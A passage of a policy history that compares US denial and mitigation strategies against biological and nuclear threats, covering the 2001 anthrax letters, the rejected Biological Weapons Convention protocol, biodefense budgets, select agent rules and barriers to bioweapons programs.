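Ron Brookmeyer and Natalie Blades of Johns Hopkins University estimated that preventive antibiotics averted about nine more cases of inhalational anthrax at a Florida media company and postal facilities in New Jersey and Washington. Eight people at these sites had developed the disease, and about 5,000 had received antibiotics (CIDRAP News, *Without prophylactic antibiotics, anthrax cases among three groups might have doubled*, 2002).

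That figure depends on how long anthrax usually takes to appear. Brookmeyer and Blades assumed a typical delay of 11 days, based on a 1979 outbreak in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. When they assumed 15 days, their estimate rose to 26. The CDC's average of 4.5 days would suggest less benefit, but it is probably too short, because antibiotics would have stopped the slowest-developing infections and left investigators only the quickest to count.

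Many people also stopped taking the pills. *Antimicrobial Postexposure Prophylaxis for Anthrax* (Shepard, Soriano-Gabarro and colleagues, 2002) found that only 44% of people at six sites kept to the 60-day course. The rate was 64% at Brentwood, where two workers had died, and 21% at a New York postal facility. Even so, the CDC heard of no further cases at sites where exposed people had started antibiotics. Most of them had probably inhaled few spores or none, so this is weak evidence of how well an incomplete course would protect people after a heavier attack. People who inhale a large dose may need antibiotics for four months or more.

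In a later study Brookmeyer modeled a faster and more complete response. Johns Hopkins Public Health's *Quick Antibiotic Response Key to Containing Anthrax* reports his finding that antibiotics given within six days of exposure and taken for 60 days would prevent about 70% of cases. In 2001 some postal workers had waited nine days for antibiotics.

The letters were an easy test of treatment in several ways. Anthrax doesn't normally spread from person to person, and the standard antibiotics all worked on this strain. The letters recovered from the first mailing even included an instruction to take penicillin. Yet doctors failed to recognize the skin infections from that mailing until a laboratory identified anthrax in a Florida patient in early October. After a silent release over a city, the first sick patients might be the only warning, and some of the people exposed with them would already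 be close to the second stage.

### What medicine can do after a nuclear explosion

Blast and heat carry most of the energy of a nuclear explosion. A terrorist group might manage a bomb with the force of about 10,000 tons of TNT, which would kill people across several square kilometers within seconds or minutes. It would also destroy some of the hospitals that survivors needed. The Hiroshima bomb killed or injured most of the city's doctors and nurses.

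Drugs can help some people who survive the blast and burns but absorb radiation, either from the explosion itself or from fallout, the radioactive dust that drifts downwind. A dose of more than about 2 gray, the unit of absorbed radiation, damages the bone marrow, which makes blood cells, and patients may die weeks later of infection or bleeding. About 4 gray kills roughly half of people who receive no medical care.

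In 2015 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved filgrastim for these patients. The cancer drug makes the marrow produce more infection-fighting cells. Researchers couldn't ethically irradiate people to test it, so the agency relied on experiments with monkeys. The radiation dose killed 59% of untreated monkeys within 60 days, compared with 21% of those given filgrastim starting the next day.

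Filgrastim's benefit is substantial, but only in a limited range of radiation doses. Above about 10 gray, radiation also destroys the lining of the gut, and no approved drug repairs it. Filgrastim does nothing for burns or crushed limbs, and many people close enough to the explosion to receive a dangerous dose of radiation would have those injuries as well. Patients need repeated injections and blood tests at a time when hospitals may be full or without power.

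The other radiation drugs have narrower uses. Potassium iodide keeps radioactive iodine out of the thyroid if a person takes it shortly before exposure or within a few hours afterward, but it protects no other organ. The drugs that clear cesium and plutonium from the body are better suited to a dirty bomb than to a nuclear explosion.

People downwind could protect themselves more effectively by staying indoors. Fallout weakens so quickly that the dose rate drops to about a tenth of its one-hour level by seven hours after an explosion, and to about a hundredth after two days. Sheltering in a basement or the middle of a large building can reduce the dose tenfold or more. It is therefore possible to mitigate a nuclear attack, and some of the measures are cheap, but they can do very little for people near the explosion.

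### Anderljung and Hazell's rule

Anderljung and Hazell (2023) turned this contrast into a general rule in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*, using nuclear weapons as their example. A government can limit who has the means to do harm, reduce the harm once someone has acted, or respond afterward, for instance by punishing the attacker. Anderljung and Hazell argue that limits on access deserve stronger consideration where the other two work poorly.

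Nuclear weapons meet this condition. They destroy a great deal in very little time, and missile defenses may make a confrontation more likely. Governments would also rather not depend on the threat of retaliation, which could escalate a war. The remaining option is nonproliferation, so governments restrict access where they can.

Anderljung and Hazell generally prefer the later stages because a limit on access applies before anyone knows what a user intends, so it hinders legitimate work as well as misuse. They suggest weighing the harm from misuse against the value of ordinary use, and then asking how far a restriction reduces each. Treating victims after an attack does not restrict legitimate users.

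Bomb material is unusually easy to restrict in one respect, because few civilians need highly enriched uranium now that many research reactors can run on other fuel. Dangerous bacteria and viruses are harder to restrict because the scientists who develop vaccines need them. A strict limit on who may study anthrax would slow some of the people working on defenses against it.

The paper that proposes the rule also favors restricting access, even where treatment works, if the possible harm is very large or the restriction would burden legitimate users little. It cites the Biological Weapons Convention as an existing limit on access. It places chemical weapons nearer the nuclear case because there are many possible targets and harm would be hard to reduce after an attack, so controls on the weapons' chemical ingredients make sense.

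### A simple model of the choice

The treatment argument and the scarcity argument fit into one formula:

*Expected loss = attempts × chance of getting the weapon × harm*

Expected loss is the average damage over a long period, including years without an attack. If denial reduces the chance of an attack by a share *d* and mitigation reduces the harm from an attack by a share *m*, an expected loss of 100 falls to 100 × (1 − *d*) × (1 − *m*).

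The numbers in this table are invented to show how the formula works. In the nuclear case, denial removes 90% and mitigation removes 10%. In the biological case, denial removes 30% and mitigation removes 60%.

| Threat (starting loss of 100) | Denial only | Mitigation only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 10 | 90 | 9 |
| Biological | 70 | 40 | 28 |

With these numbers, a government that could use only one tool would choose denial against nuclear weapons and mitigation against germs, which is roughly what the United States did. But adding denial to mitigation would still lower the biological loss from 40 to 28. Physical conditions force a government to rely on mitigation alone only when denial achieves almost nothing. If denial removed 2% of the biological risk instead of 30%, adding it would lower the loss only from 40 to 39.2.

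Success with one tool also makes the other less useful. In the biological case, denial saves 30 points by itself but only 12 once mitigation has removed most of the harm. In the nuclear case, mitigation saves 10 points by itself but only 1 after denial. A government with good control over bomb material therefore has less reason to spend heavily on radiation drugs, and a government that trusts its vaccines has less reason to restrict access to pathogens. If either tool works less well than officials believe, they will have spent too little on the other.

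Cost can change the answer. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the biological mitigation program costs $5 billion a year and the denial program $500 million. Mitigation saves 42 points on top of denial, or about 8 per billion dollars. Denial saves only 12 points on top of mitigation, but that is 24 per billion. The next dollar can do more good in the program that saves less in total, so the fact that treatment works does not by itself justify giving denial less than 2% of the money.

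The formula treats its factors as independent, but in practice they affect one another. Chyba suggested that visible defenses might discourage some attackers, which would reduce the number of attempts as well as the harm. An attacker who knows what is in the stockpile might instead choose a germ it doesn't cover, making mitigation less effective than it looked. Denial could also stop the least capable attackers but not the most skilled, so the remaining attacks would do more damage on average.

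Officials may also care about a difference that the average doesn't show. Denial makes disasters rarer but no smaller, so a remaining nuclear loss of 10 means that a city is destroyed one-tenth as often. Mitigation alone leaves the number of biological attacks unchanged and reduces the damage from each to 40% of what it would otherwise be. People who most fear a single enormous loss might want more denial in both fields than the formula implies.

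### Contagious and engineered agents

The 60% in the biological example is close to Brookmeyer's 70% for anthrax, so it may be too high for germs in general. Pneumonic plague, a lung infection spread by coughing, is nearly always fatal unless patients get antibiotics within about a day of their first symptoms. With a contagious disease, every delay also adds patients. If cases double every three days, 100 infections become 12,800 in three weeks, so a stockpile that could have treated the first 100 patients may be far too small by then.

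Contagion also makes some treatment more valuable, since vaccinating one person may protect others. Health workers eradicated smallpox partly by finding patients and vaccinating the people around them. That method worked because smallpox has a recognizable rash, people spread it mainly after they fall ill, and a vaccine already existed. A disease that spreads before symptoms appear would leave much less time to find and vaccinate those people.

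An attacker might also choose or design a germ to defeat the available drugs. Bush's 2007 directive sorted biological threats into four groups. Traditional agents include ordinary anthrax and plague. Enhanced agents are versions altered to do more harm or resist treatment, such as the antibiotic-resistant bacteria that Soviet scientists had already produced. Emerging agents are newly discovered natural diseases, and advanced agents are new ones that someone has engineered.

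The Department of Health and Human Services was blunter about engineered germs in a draft strategy quoted in Relias Media's *Dark vision*. The department warned that new organisms might "completely bypass our countermeasures" and that doctors might mistake them for natural diseases. The officials responsible for buying countermeasures therefore knew the main objection to relying on them. Their answer, in Bush's directive, was to buy specific products against known threats while funding broader drugs and faster ways to make new ones. Bush also told departments to plan for non-drug measures. Masks and isolation, for example, can slow an outbreak that no medicine can yet treat.

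### Countermeasures that don't exist yet

A treatment window is useful only if someone has already made the treatment and can deliver it in time. According to *Epidemiologic Investigations of Bioterrorism-Related Anthrax, New Jersey, 2001*, New Jersey drew its antibiotics from the federal stockpile in 2001 and handed them out in stages at two local hospitals. Officials began with ciprofloxacin and switched to doxycycline, another common antibiotic, when tests showed that it would also work. Both drugs were already on the market, so nobody had to develop a product or test its safety during the emergency.

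For a new disease, those steps come after the outbreak starts. Koblentz's estimate of eight to ten years for a biodefense vaccine was typical when Congress created BioShield. Companies later produced the first authorized COVID-19 vaccines in about 11 months, which was exceptionally fast but still much longer than any patient's treatment window. Bush acknowledged in his directive that the government could not develop and stockpile a countermeasure against every possible threat.

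Treatability depends partly on what governments pay for, which is a problem for the claim that it determined policy. In 2001 no approved vaccine or drug existed for Ebola, although the disease usually takes more than a week to appear. Officials could have treated Ebola more like a nuclear explosion and put most of their effort into keeping the virus away from attackers. Instead, the government regulated laboratories and also paid for years of research on vaccines and treatments. The FDA approved the first Ebola vaccine in December 2019 and the first drug in October 2020. For most of the period after the anthrax letters, the government was paying for research that might make Ebola treatable, whereas no amount of medical research could have done the same for people close to a nuclear blast.

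## The view that politics and existing institutions decided it

A third explanation attributes the two policies to officials' decisions, such as the one to fund Ebola research. On this view, the physical differences between germs and nuclear material ruled out some options but left many others, and officials chose what suited their agencies, their budgets and the politics of the moment. They could have done much more to keep germs away from attackers. For example, in July 2001, eight weeks before someone mailed the first anthrax letters, the Bush administration rejected a draft protocol meant to strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention.

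### The inspection protocol of 2001

The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors, largely because the Soviet Union resisted them during the treaty negotiations, according to Robert Sherman's *Avoiding the Plague* (2007). From 1995 the convention's members met in Geneva to negotiate a protocol to the treaty, under which countries would declare relevant laboratories and factories and accept visits to them. By 2001 the chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, had turned a 343-page draft full of disputed wording into a 218-page compromise. On July 25 the chief American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the group that the United States would not support it, even with changes.

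Mahley (2001), in *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol*, based his argument mainly on the number of sites. American officials estimated that thousands of places in the United States alone, perhaps tens of thousands, could be relevant to the convention, and the list changed constantly. Chemical weapons inspections work, he said, because only a limited number of plants make the key ingredients, and those plants need recognizable equipment. If a government leaves one off its declaration, the omission is suspicious. But almost any sizable biological facility could switch to weapons work, so an omission would prove little.

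Governments would therefore have declared a nearly random selection of sites, and inspectors would have visited a random selection of those. Suppose, hypothetically, that a country had 10,000 relevant sites, declared 100 and received 10 visits a year. Inspectors would see one site in a thousand each year. Mahley added that most visits would go to the countries least likely to cheat, because most of the world's biological work takes place there. American officials had also considered the most intrusive inspections physically possible and concluded that even those would not produce reliable information.

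Mahley's other objections concerned American interests. The United States had the largest biodefense program that any participant had described, so it had the most secrets to lose. Visitors to a drug company could infer the size of its market from its production capacity, or copy the layout that made it efficient. A company that used its right to withhold information might look guilty, and competitors could exploit that with false accusations. Some delegations also wanted countries, once the protocol took effect, to give up their separate export controls, which were another form of denial, but Mahley refused.

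A treaty also needs two thirds of the votes in the Senate, which had rejected a ban on nuclear tests in 1999. Mahley said parts of the draft violated conditions for Senate approval that the United States had explained many times, though he didn't list them.

The first group of reasons applies the scarcity argument to inspectors instead of thieves, and the second is political. Other people who knew the same facts about biology weighed them differently. Two weeks before Mahley's speech, former ambassador James Leonard acknowledged at a House hearing that the protocol was imperfect but said that completing it would make the United States safer (State Department, *The Biological Weapons Convention*, 2001). On the day of the speech, India's ambassador, Rakesh Sood, told the meeting Mahley addressed that he was confident of reaching an agreement (*Statement by Ambassador Rakesh Sood*, 2001).

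Sherman, a former State Department official, thought opposition from American biotechnology companies was perhaps the most serious obstacle to any inspection agreement. These companies earn their money in the short period before competitors bring out similar products, so they fear industrial spies among the inspectors. Sherman estimated that an agreement allowing visits without notice might cost the United States $70 million a year, less than 1% of its biodefense spending.

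The change of president in 2009 offers a partial test of whether Bush's distaste for treaties settled the matter. In December 2008 a bipartisan commission under former senators Bob Graham and Jim Talent called the withdrawal from the talks "fundamentally sound" and advised against restarting them. The Obama administration also declined to restart them, as the Arms Control Association's *Seeking Biosecurity Without Verification* reported. The decision may have been political, then, but it wasn't merely partisan. Obama's choice fits Mahley's argument about numbers, but it fits equally well with a lasting wish to protect companies and secret defensive research.

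### Who received the new money

Before the anthrax letters, the Defense Department was the main spender on biodefense, with about $1.0 billion of the $1.6 billion total in FY2001, by the figures Sherman used. Over the next three years, its biodefense spending grew by 35% after inflation, while that of civilian agencies grew roughly ninefold. Congress sent most of the new money to Health and Human Services, whose staff had just treated civilian victims, rather than to the Pentagon, where inertia alone would have sent it.

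That choice of department did much to determine the policy. Of the $4.3 billion that Health and Human Services requested for biodefense in FY2007, Sherman's table shows about $6 million for denial, nearly all of it for registering laboratories. The Defense and State departments together ran 85% of the government's denial work against germs, including the biological part of the program that secured Soviet weapons. If Congress had expanded those departments' programs instead, the government might have spent more on denial and less on vaccines, although nobody can know how much more.

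One political advantage of countermeasures was that they promised benefits even if no terrorist struck again, as Chyba had pointed out in 2002. A White House fact sheet for the press, *President Bush Signs Biodefense for the 21st Century* (2004), claimed that better defenses would also help against natural outbreaks such as SARS, the lung disease that had spread from China the year before. A lawmaker who considered bioterrorism unlikely could vote for the money for that reason.

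The spending was also spread widely. The fact sheet lists $4.4 billion for state and local health systems since 2001, and more than $1.5 billion a year for biodefense research at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which gives most of its money to universities and other outside laboratories. Sherman's figures include another $1.7 billion for laboratories and other research buildings from FY2001 to FY2007. Governors, universities and drug companies therefore had reasons to defend these budgets. But contracts don't explain the difference between the two policies very well, because American companies and the Energy Department's laboratories also did much of the work of securing nuclear sites in Russia.

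The need for foreign consent distinguishes the two policies better. The protocol needed agreement among dozens of governments before it even reached the Senate, while buying smallpox vaccine required a manufacturer and money from Congress. The nuclear programs also depended on foreign governments, but Russia had been accepting American help with its warheads and uranium for a decade. It was less open about germs. Sherman noted that Russia still refused to open several sites that its own Defense Ministry admitted were former germ-weapons laboratories, so the United States could not have paid for better locks there even if it had wanted to.

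Officials could also publicize how much they had spent on biodefense, but they had no comparable figure for attacks prevented by securing pathogens in foreign laboratories. In April 2004 the administration announced that biodefense and public health spending had reached $5.2 billion, 17 times the 2001 level, according to CIDRAP's *Bush administration catalogs biodefense gains, promises more*. That implies only about $300 million in 2001, so the comparison must have left out the Defense Department.

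### The strategies of 2002 and 2004

The Bush administration set out its reasoning in two documents. The earlier, the White House's *National Strategy to Combat Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2002), uses the same three headings for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. "Counterproliferation" means deterring, intercepting or destroying an enemy's weapons and defending against their use. "Nonproliferation" covers treaties, export controls and help in securing materials. "Consequence management" means responding to an attack. On paper, the government planned both denial and mitigation against all three kinds of weapon.

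The commitments under these headings differ greatly in detail. On nuclear weapons, the administration wanted every member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty to accept stronger IAEA inspections and wanted more money for the agency. It also proposed a treaty to end the production of fissile material for weapons, more work with Russia, and less use of highly enriched uranium and separated plutonium worldwide. On the Biological Weapons Convention, it promised only to identify and promote "constructive and realistic measures," none of which it named. Its other specific commitment on biological weapons was to strengthen the Australia Group, an informal group of countries that coordinate export controls on chemical and biological goods.

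Elsewhere the administration promised to support arms control agreements "currently in force." That promise covered nuclear inspections but not biological ones, because the administration had rejected those 17 months earlier.

Existing nuclear institutions seem to have mattered more than the president's general attitude to treaties. Bush's National Security Strategy of September 2002 gave traditional nonproliferation one paragraph, while Clinton's 1999 version had discussed several treaties in detail. The Arms Control Association noted that the only item in Bush's paragraph was an agreement among the Group of Eight industrial powers to help Russia dispose of weapons. The administration was skeptical of arms control, but it kept paying for such a program, which already had staff and contracts.

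The institutional explanation partly depends on scarcity. Governments could create the IAEA's inspections partly because few sites handle fissile material, so some of what looks like institutional habit in 2002 comes from the physics of uranium. But the Soviet Union refused to let inspectors into biological sites because it was running a huge secret weapons program, not because bacteria are common.

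In the second document, the 2004 presidential directive *Biodefense for the 21st Century*, Bush called preventing attacks "by far the most cost-effective approach to biodefense." He promised to expand diplomacy, export controls and threat reduction, and to tighten control over access to pathogens. He divided the program into four parts: awareness of threats, prevention and protection, surveillance and detection, and response and recovery.

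His list of ten accomplishments suggests the opposite. Two are clearly denial, and a third combines prevention with detection and response. Several of the rest include a quantity, such as enough smallpox vaccine for every American, delivery of medicines within 12 hours, and a thirtyfold increase in research funding at Health and Human Services, but neither of the two denial items does.

The directive also assigned responsibility unevenly. It put Health and Human Services in charge of medical care and countermeasures, Homeland Security in charge of planning, and the Environmental Protection Agency in charge of decontamination standards. For prevention, it named the State, Defense and Justice departments and the intelligence agencies but put none of them in charge. Bush gave detailed orders in a classified version, so the public text may understate the work on denial. Still, the published budgets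 match the list of accomplishments much more closely than they match the sentence about cost-effectiveness.

### Why the military left biodefense to civilians

In *American Biodefense*, the political scientist Frank L. Smith III attributes the rise of the civilian agencies to military thinking rather than to contracts or votes. He argues that organizations see problems through the ideas they already use to solve them. The armed forces think about bullets, blasts and precise targeting. Disease does its damage days later, with nothing to see at the moment of attack, so officers had trouble treating it as a military problem.

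Like Chyba, Smith blames the label "weapons of mass destruction," which he thinks led the military to assume that its chemical specialists were also competent in biology. His short summary of the book, *Frank L. Smith III's "American Biodefense"* (2014), describes the Pentagon's plan in the 1990s to vaccinate the whole force against anthrax. A vaccine had existed for decades, but supplies ran short, and the Pentagon cut the plan back first to troops in the Persian Gulf and Korea and then to the Gulf alone. Smith argues that civilian health agencies gave biodefense more support because they had different habits of thought.

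The White House conceded part of this in 2002, writing that American defenses against biological weapons had long followed the approach to chemical weapons despite fundamental differences between the two. The budget fits Smith's argument less well, since the Pentagon spent more on biodefense than any other agency before the anthrax letters. But the $1.0 billion it spent was only about a third of 1% of its budget at the time, which is compatible with neglect.

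Kavita Berger, a biosecurity specialist, reviewed Smith's book for the Arms Control Association in *Playing Offense and Defense on Biological Weapons* (2015) and found its historical evidence weak. Smith relied on documents to establish what Cold War officials intended and interviewed only present-day experts. He also wrote that the US government knew about the Soviet germ program throughout the Cold War, whereas other historians think it knew very little before 1989. If they are right, officers may have neglected biodefense because they underestimated the threat, not because of a mental block. Berger also thought Smith gave too little weight to the Army's own medical research institute, and noted that few of the civilian agencies he admired had biodefense as an explicit mission.

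Even if Smith is right, he explains who ran biodefense better than why the US neglected denying access to dangerous material. His subject is defense against disease, and an army that took germs more seriously might have bought vaccines sooner.

### Whether prevention was neglected

Critics of the budget included the arms control groups that had compiled the figures. The Federation of American Scientists' *Breakdown of Federal Funding for Biodefense 2001-2007* drew attention to the tiny share for prevention, and Sherman agreed that the most effective policy was to stop terrorists from getting biological weapons. According to RUSI's *Bioterrorism Blowback*, the Graham-Talent commission warned that defensive policies since the anthrax letters might have made the country more vulnerable. Sherman thought the planned expansion of laboratories might be excessive and even dangerous. The FBI's conclusion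 that a scientist at an Army laboratory sent the letters lends some support to that concern.

Their opponents replied that there was little prevention to spend money on. At a 2008 briefing on Capitol Hill, Gerald Epstein of the Center for Strategic and International Studies said that export controls like those used for nuclear technology would not solve the problem, because poorer countries need biotechnology for their development. The Federation of American Scientists' *Understanding President Bush's FY2009 Biodefense Budget Request* reports his remarks. Sherman, who wanted more prevention, partly agreed. He saw no reason for the prevention budget to approach spending on defense.

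His own proposals show how cheap denial was. He wanted civilian laboratories to meet military security standards and to require two people with two keys to open a store of dangerous pathogens. At $200,000 for each of about 300 laboratories, the physical work would cost $60 million (his text gives $6 million, apparently an arithmetic slip), and background checks would add $7 million or $8 million. If the government had paid for all of this in one year, along with his $70 million for international inspections, the total would have been less than 4% of biodefense spending.

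A small share of the budget is therefore poor evidence of neglect. The low cost is also a problem for the government's defenders, since the whole package came to less than one week of federal biodefense spending. Officials who considered prevention the best value could have funded it without giving up any vaccines. Those controls might not have stopped a capable attacker, but cost can't have been the reason for leaving them out.

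The government did work on prevention. Funding for it more than doubled, from $61 million in FY2001 to $146 million in FY2007. Ford (2019), the head of the State Department's nonproliferation bureau, said in the speech *Biosecurity, Biological Weapons Nonproliferation, and Their Future* that the bureau had worked with more than 40 countries over a decade, in part on making laboratories safer and more secure.

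Obama's advisers tried to shift the emphasis of biodefense. Their 2009 strategy on biological threats relied on better access to medical science abroad, stronger norms against misuse, and identifying and stopping people who sought weapons. An undersecretary presented it to diplomats in a Geneva conference room, whereas Obama had announced his nuclear plans earlier that year before tens of thousands of people. The Arms Control Association's *Accelerating Threat, Stalled Strategy* (2012) criticized him for this contrast. The three civilian countermeasure programs continued after his presidency.

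### What came before 2001

The attacks of 2001 can't have created either policy, because both already existed. In 1999 the United States was pursuing both denial and mitigation against biological weapons. The Clinton administration had begun the medical stockpile while its diplomats were still negotiating a protocol on biological inspections. By the time the first anthrax victims fell ill, the United States had dropped out of those talks, the only international ones on the subject, but had kept the stockpile. The anthrax letters then led to an increase in stockpile funding, from $51 million in FY2001 to a request of $400 million for FY2005.

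This order of events is the best evidence for the political view. If the anthrax letters had arrived in 2000, while the negotiations were still open, Congress might have wanted inspections as well as medicine. Fear of an attack might instead have made Americans keener to protect their defensive laboratories from foreign visitors. The administration did become more protective of them after the letters, and it did not return to the protocol.

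### Other governments

European governments faced the same pathogens as the United States but had more faith in the protocol. The European Union supported Tóth's compromise text, and in April 2002 Britain published its own proposals for strengthening the convention. If biology had determined the American rejection, those governments should have reached the same conclusion. But European governments also bought vaccine. Britain signed a £32 million contract for smallpox vaccine that same month, and Germany and France, like the United States, set out to hold enough for their whole populations.

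Britain also tightened control of pathogens. A law of December 2001 required laboratories to tell the government which listed agents they held and allowed the police to demand better security. Like the American laboratory rules of 2002, the law cost the treasury little. On the nuclear side, the Group of Eight agreed in June 2002 to raise up to $20 billion over ten years to secure and dismantle weapons, mainly in Russia, and the United States pledged half. European countries spent most of their contributions on old nuclear submarines and chemical weapons, and little on biology.

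Policy therefore moved in much the same direction on both sides of the Atlantic, which counts against a purely American explanation, but the scale differed. No European government created a guaranteed market like BioShield, with its $5.6 billion over ten years. EU members discussed a shared vaccine reserve after 2001 but kept their stocks national, and they did not adopt a law allowing joint purchases of countermeasures until 2013. The EU's agency for health emergencies dates from 2021 and has a budget of about €6 billion for 2022 to 2027. That is roughly €2 per resident each year, compared with about $8.50 for BARDA, BioShield and the American stockpile, although the European figure leaves out national stockpiles.

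Britain may be an exception. In 2023 its government said it spent about £1.5 billion a year on biological security, a large sum for an economy about an eighth the size of the American one. But that total includes work on natural outbreaks and animal disease, so Britain's spending on defense against attacks is unclear from that figure.

European support for the protocol is also weaker evidence than it looks, because governments could back a treaty that Washington had blocked without taking on any obligations. In 1997, countries that wanted to ban landmines signed a treaty without the United States. The protocol's supporters could have tried the same for biological inspections, at least among themselves, but they did not.

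## Whether biology has anything that can be withheld

The three explanations differ on how much protection the United States gave up by spending so little on denying attackers the means to make biological weapons. If it spent little because there was nothing to guard, it gave up almost no protection. If officials chose medicine because it worked, or because it suited their agencies, they may have neglected controls that would have helped. An attacker might need a dangerous organism, production equipment, skilled people or DNA made to order, and a government could try to control any of these.

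### Pathogen collections

In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with ties to white supremacist groups, ordered three vials of plague bacteria by mail, using the letterhead of a laboratory he had invented. The supplier, a national culture collection, became suspicious when he phoned to complain about slow delivery. No federal law prohibited him from owning the bacteria, so prosecutors charged him with fraud.

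In 1996 Congress told federal health officials to list the most dangerous germs and toxins, known as select agents, and to regulate their shipment. The law did not cover possession, so a laboratory that held anthrax but never sent it anywhere didn't have to tell the government. When the anthrax letters arrived, the FBI had no complete list of laboratories to check.

The Bioterrorism Act of 2002 requires any institution that holds a select agent to register with the CDC or the Agriculture Department, secure the agent, accept inspections and report any loss or theft. The FBI checks everyone who will have access for disqualifying facts such as a serious criminal record. Since 2012, stricter rules have applied to the dozen or so most dangerous agents, including anthrax and Ebola. For these agents, employers must judge each person's reliability before granting access and keep watching for warning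 signs afterward.

The select agent rules are the nearest American equivalent in biology to the guarding of uranium, but they leave out far more. Some germs are too common to list. The Rajneesh followers in Oregon bought their salmonella from a medical supplier, and salmonella, an everyday cause of food poisoning, is still not a select agent. A list can also miss a newly discovered or altered organism. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026) reports that in July 2026 the White House replaced its oversight of risky experiments on a limited list of pathogens with a test based on possible consequences. That policy governs which research may go ahead, but the select agent list still determines who must register.

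Registered institutions have also lost control of what they held. According to Homeland Security News Wire's *Enhancing Border Biosecurity in the Age of AI-Enabled Biology*, the Defense Department shipped live anthrax for years to laboratories in several states and abroad, and officials have discovered unlicensed laboratories only by accident. In Reedley, California, a city code inspector found one in 2022 after noticing a garden hose running into a supposedly empty warehouse.

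As Chyba noted, guarding collections also leaves natural sources open. Yet Harris and the Rajneesh followers both ordered bacteria from suppliers. Aum Shinrikyo sent a party to Zaire in 1992, apparently to find Ebola, but there is no good evidence that it brought back any virus. These cases suggest that controls on collections would have hindered some of the people who tried to get pathogens. Three cases can't show that natural sources are useless, though, and Harris and the Rajneesh followers had no reason to try them while buying was easy.

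### The source of the 2001 anthrax

The anthrax letters are the most important case for controls on collections. The spores belonged to the Ames strain, which scientists had isolated from a dead cow in Texas in 1981 and shared among laboratories. Some of the bacteria grown from the letters looked slightly different, and researchers traced the differences to mutations. The FBI then gathered more than 1,000 Ames samples from laboratories in the United States and abroad and tested them for four of these mutations. Eight samples had all four, and according to laboratory records, all eight descended from a single flask at the Army's medical research institute at Fort Detrick, Maryland.

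Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who had worked on anthrax vaccines there for two decades, was responsible for the flask. More than 100 people had access to it or to material taken from it, and the FBI said it had ruled out all the others. It also cited the unusually long nights Ivins had spent alone in the laboratory shortly before each mailing. He killed himself in July 2008, before prosecutors could charge him, and the Justice Department closed the case in 2010, concluding that he had acted alone.

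No court ever tested that conclusion, and the FBI had already spent years investigating the wrong man, Steven Hatfill, who had also worked at Fort Detrick. The government settled his lawsuit in 2008 for $5.8 million. In 2011 a committee of the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, found that the genetic evidence was consistent with the flask as the source but could not prove it alone, because the same mutations might have arisen independently in another culture. In 2014 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the FBI had not measured the uncertainty in its genetic tests. Some of Ivins's colleagues doubted that he could have prepared the spores unnoticed, and investigators found no spores in his home or car.

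These doubts are mostly about which laboratory the spores came from and who was responsible. The evidence that they came from some laboratory's stock is much stronger, because Ames was a research strain that few institutions held. The only fatal germ attack in modern American history therefore probably began with a laboratory's failure to control its stock, which counts against the view that biology has nothing worth guarding.

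Locks and registration would not have stopped the man the FBI accused, because he had permission to be there. A panel of psychiatrists and other specialists that reviewed his medical records reported in 2011 that his history should have disqualified him from handling anthrax and that the Army had not examined it properly. The reliability checks introduced in 2012 address this weakness. Nuclear sites have the same weakness, but a worker there would have to smuggle out kilograms of uranium rather than a trace of bacteria.

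### Whether more laboratories meant more people with access

Biodefense money paid for new laboratories and more researchers, so spending on countermeasures may have made it harder to restrict access to dangerous pathogens. GAO reported in 2009 that the number of registered laboratories at the second-highest level of containment, with sealed rooms and controlled airflow, had risen from 415 in 2004 to 1,362 in 2008. It also found that no federal agency was responsible for knowing how many such laboratories the country had or needed. The Graham-Talent commission put the number of people cleared to handle select agents at nearly 15,000 in 2008.

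Nobody knows how many people had access before the 2001 anthrax letters, because laboratories did not yet have to register possession. Some institutions destroyed their samples rather than guard them, as Iowa State University did with its anthrax in October 2001, so the number of people with access may not have risen as fast as the number of laboratories. The growth later partly reversed, with registered institutions falling from around 400 in 2008 to about 230 in the early 2020s.

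If, hypothetically, one cleared person in 100,000 misused that access each year, the country should expect a case about every 20 years with 5,000 cleared people. With 15,000, it should expect one about every seven years. Better vetting could offset growth in the number of cleared people by lowering the rate of misuse. A laboratory that helps produce a vaccine may also save more lives than its staff put at risk, but officials had no estimate of either when they expanded the program.

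### Equipment

Controls on equipment are older than controls on germs and have worked less well. The Australia Group began coordinating export licenses in 1985, after Iraq used chemical weapons against Iran. It added biological equipment to its lists in the early 1990s, although ordinary industry uses the same machines.

Export controls slowed Iraq's biological weapons program but did not stop it. In the late 1980s, a Swiss company could not get a license to sell Iraq large fermenters, so Iraq took fermenters from a veterinary vaccine plant. The refusal delayed the program and reduced its quality. Purchase records were more useful later, when United Nations inspectors used them to find that Iraq had imported tons of the nutrients used to grow bacteria, far more than its hospitals could use. Iraq could not account for a large part of the nutrients. In July 1995, after four years of denials,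 it admitted that it had produced biological weapons agents.

Iraq's purchases looked odd because its government was buying in bulk. A small group might buy no more than an ordinary business does. Restricting equipment is therefore a poor way to block biological weapons, though sales records can help expose a large program.

### Skill

In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley draws on interviews with former Soviet and American weapons scientists to argue that most programs fail because they can't build or keep expertise. She considers this difficulty the strongest barrier to bioweapons, though nobody designed it as one. Much of the necessary skill is tacit knowledge, which people learn by practice and from one another and cannot fully write down. It usually belongs to a team, so it fades when the team breaks up.

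The Soviet program employed tens of thousands of people. Even so, its plant at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan took several years to produce an anthrax weapon that Soviet scientists elsewhere had already developed, although the plant had their documents and some of their experienced staff. In her account, organization matters as much as talent. Scientists learn by sharing their failures, but a secret program restricts what they can tell one another, and its managers often reward loyalty or good news. If she is right, terrorists face a worse version of these problems than governments do, since they must also hide from the police.

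Her best-known example is Aum Shinrikyo, a sect with thousands of members, hundreds of millions of dollars and several trained scientists. In the summer of 1993 it sprayed what it believed was deadly anthrax from the roof of its building in Tokyo. Neighbors complained of a foul smell, but nobody is known to have fallen ill. Its attempts with botulinum toxin, a bacterial poison, also failed.

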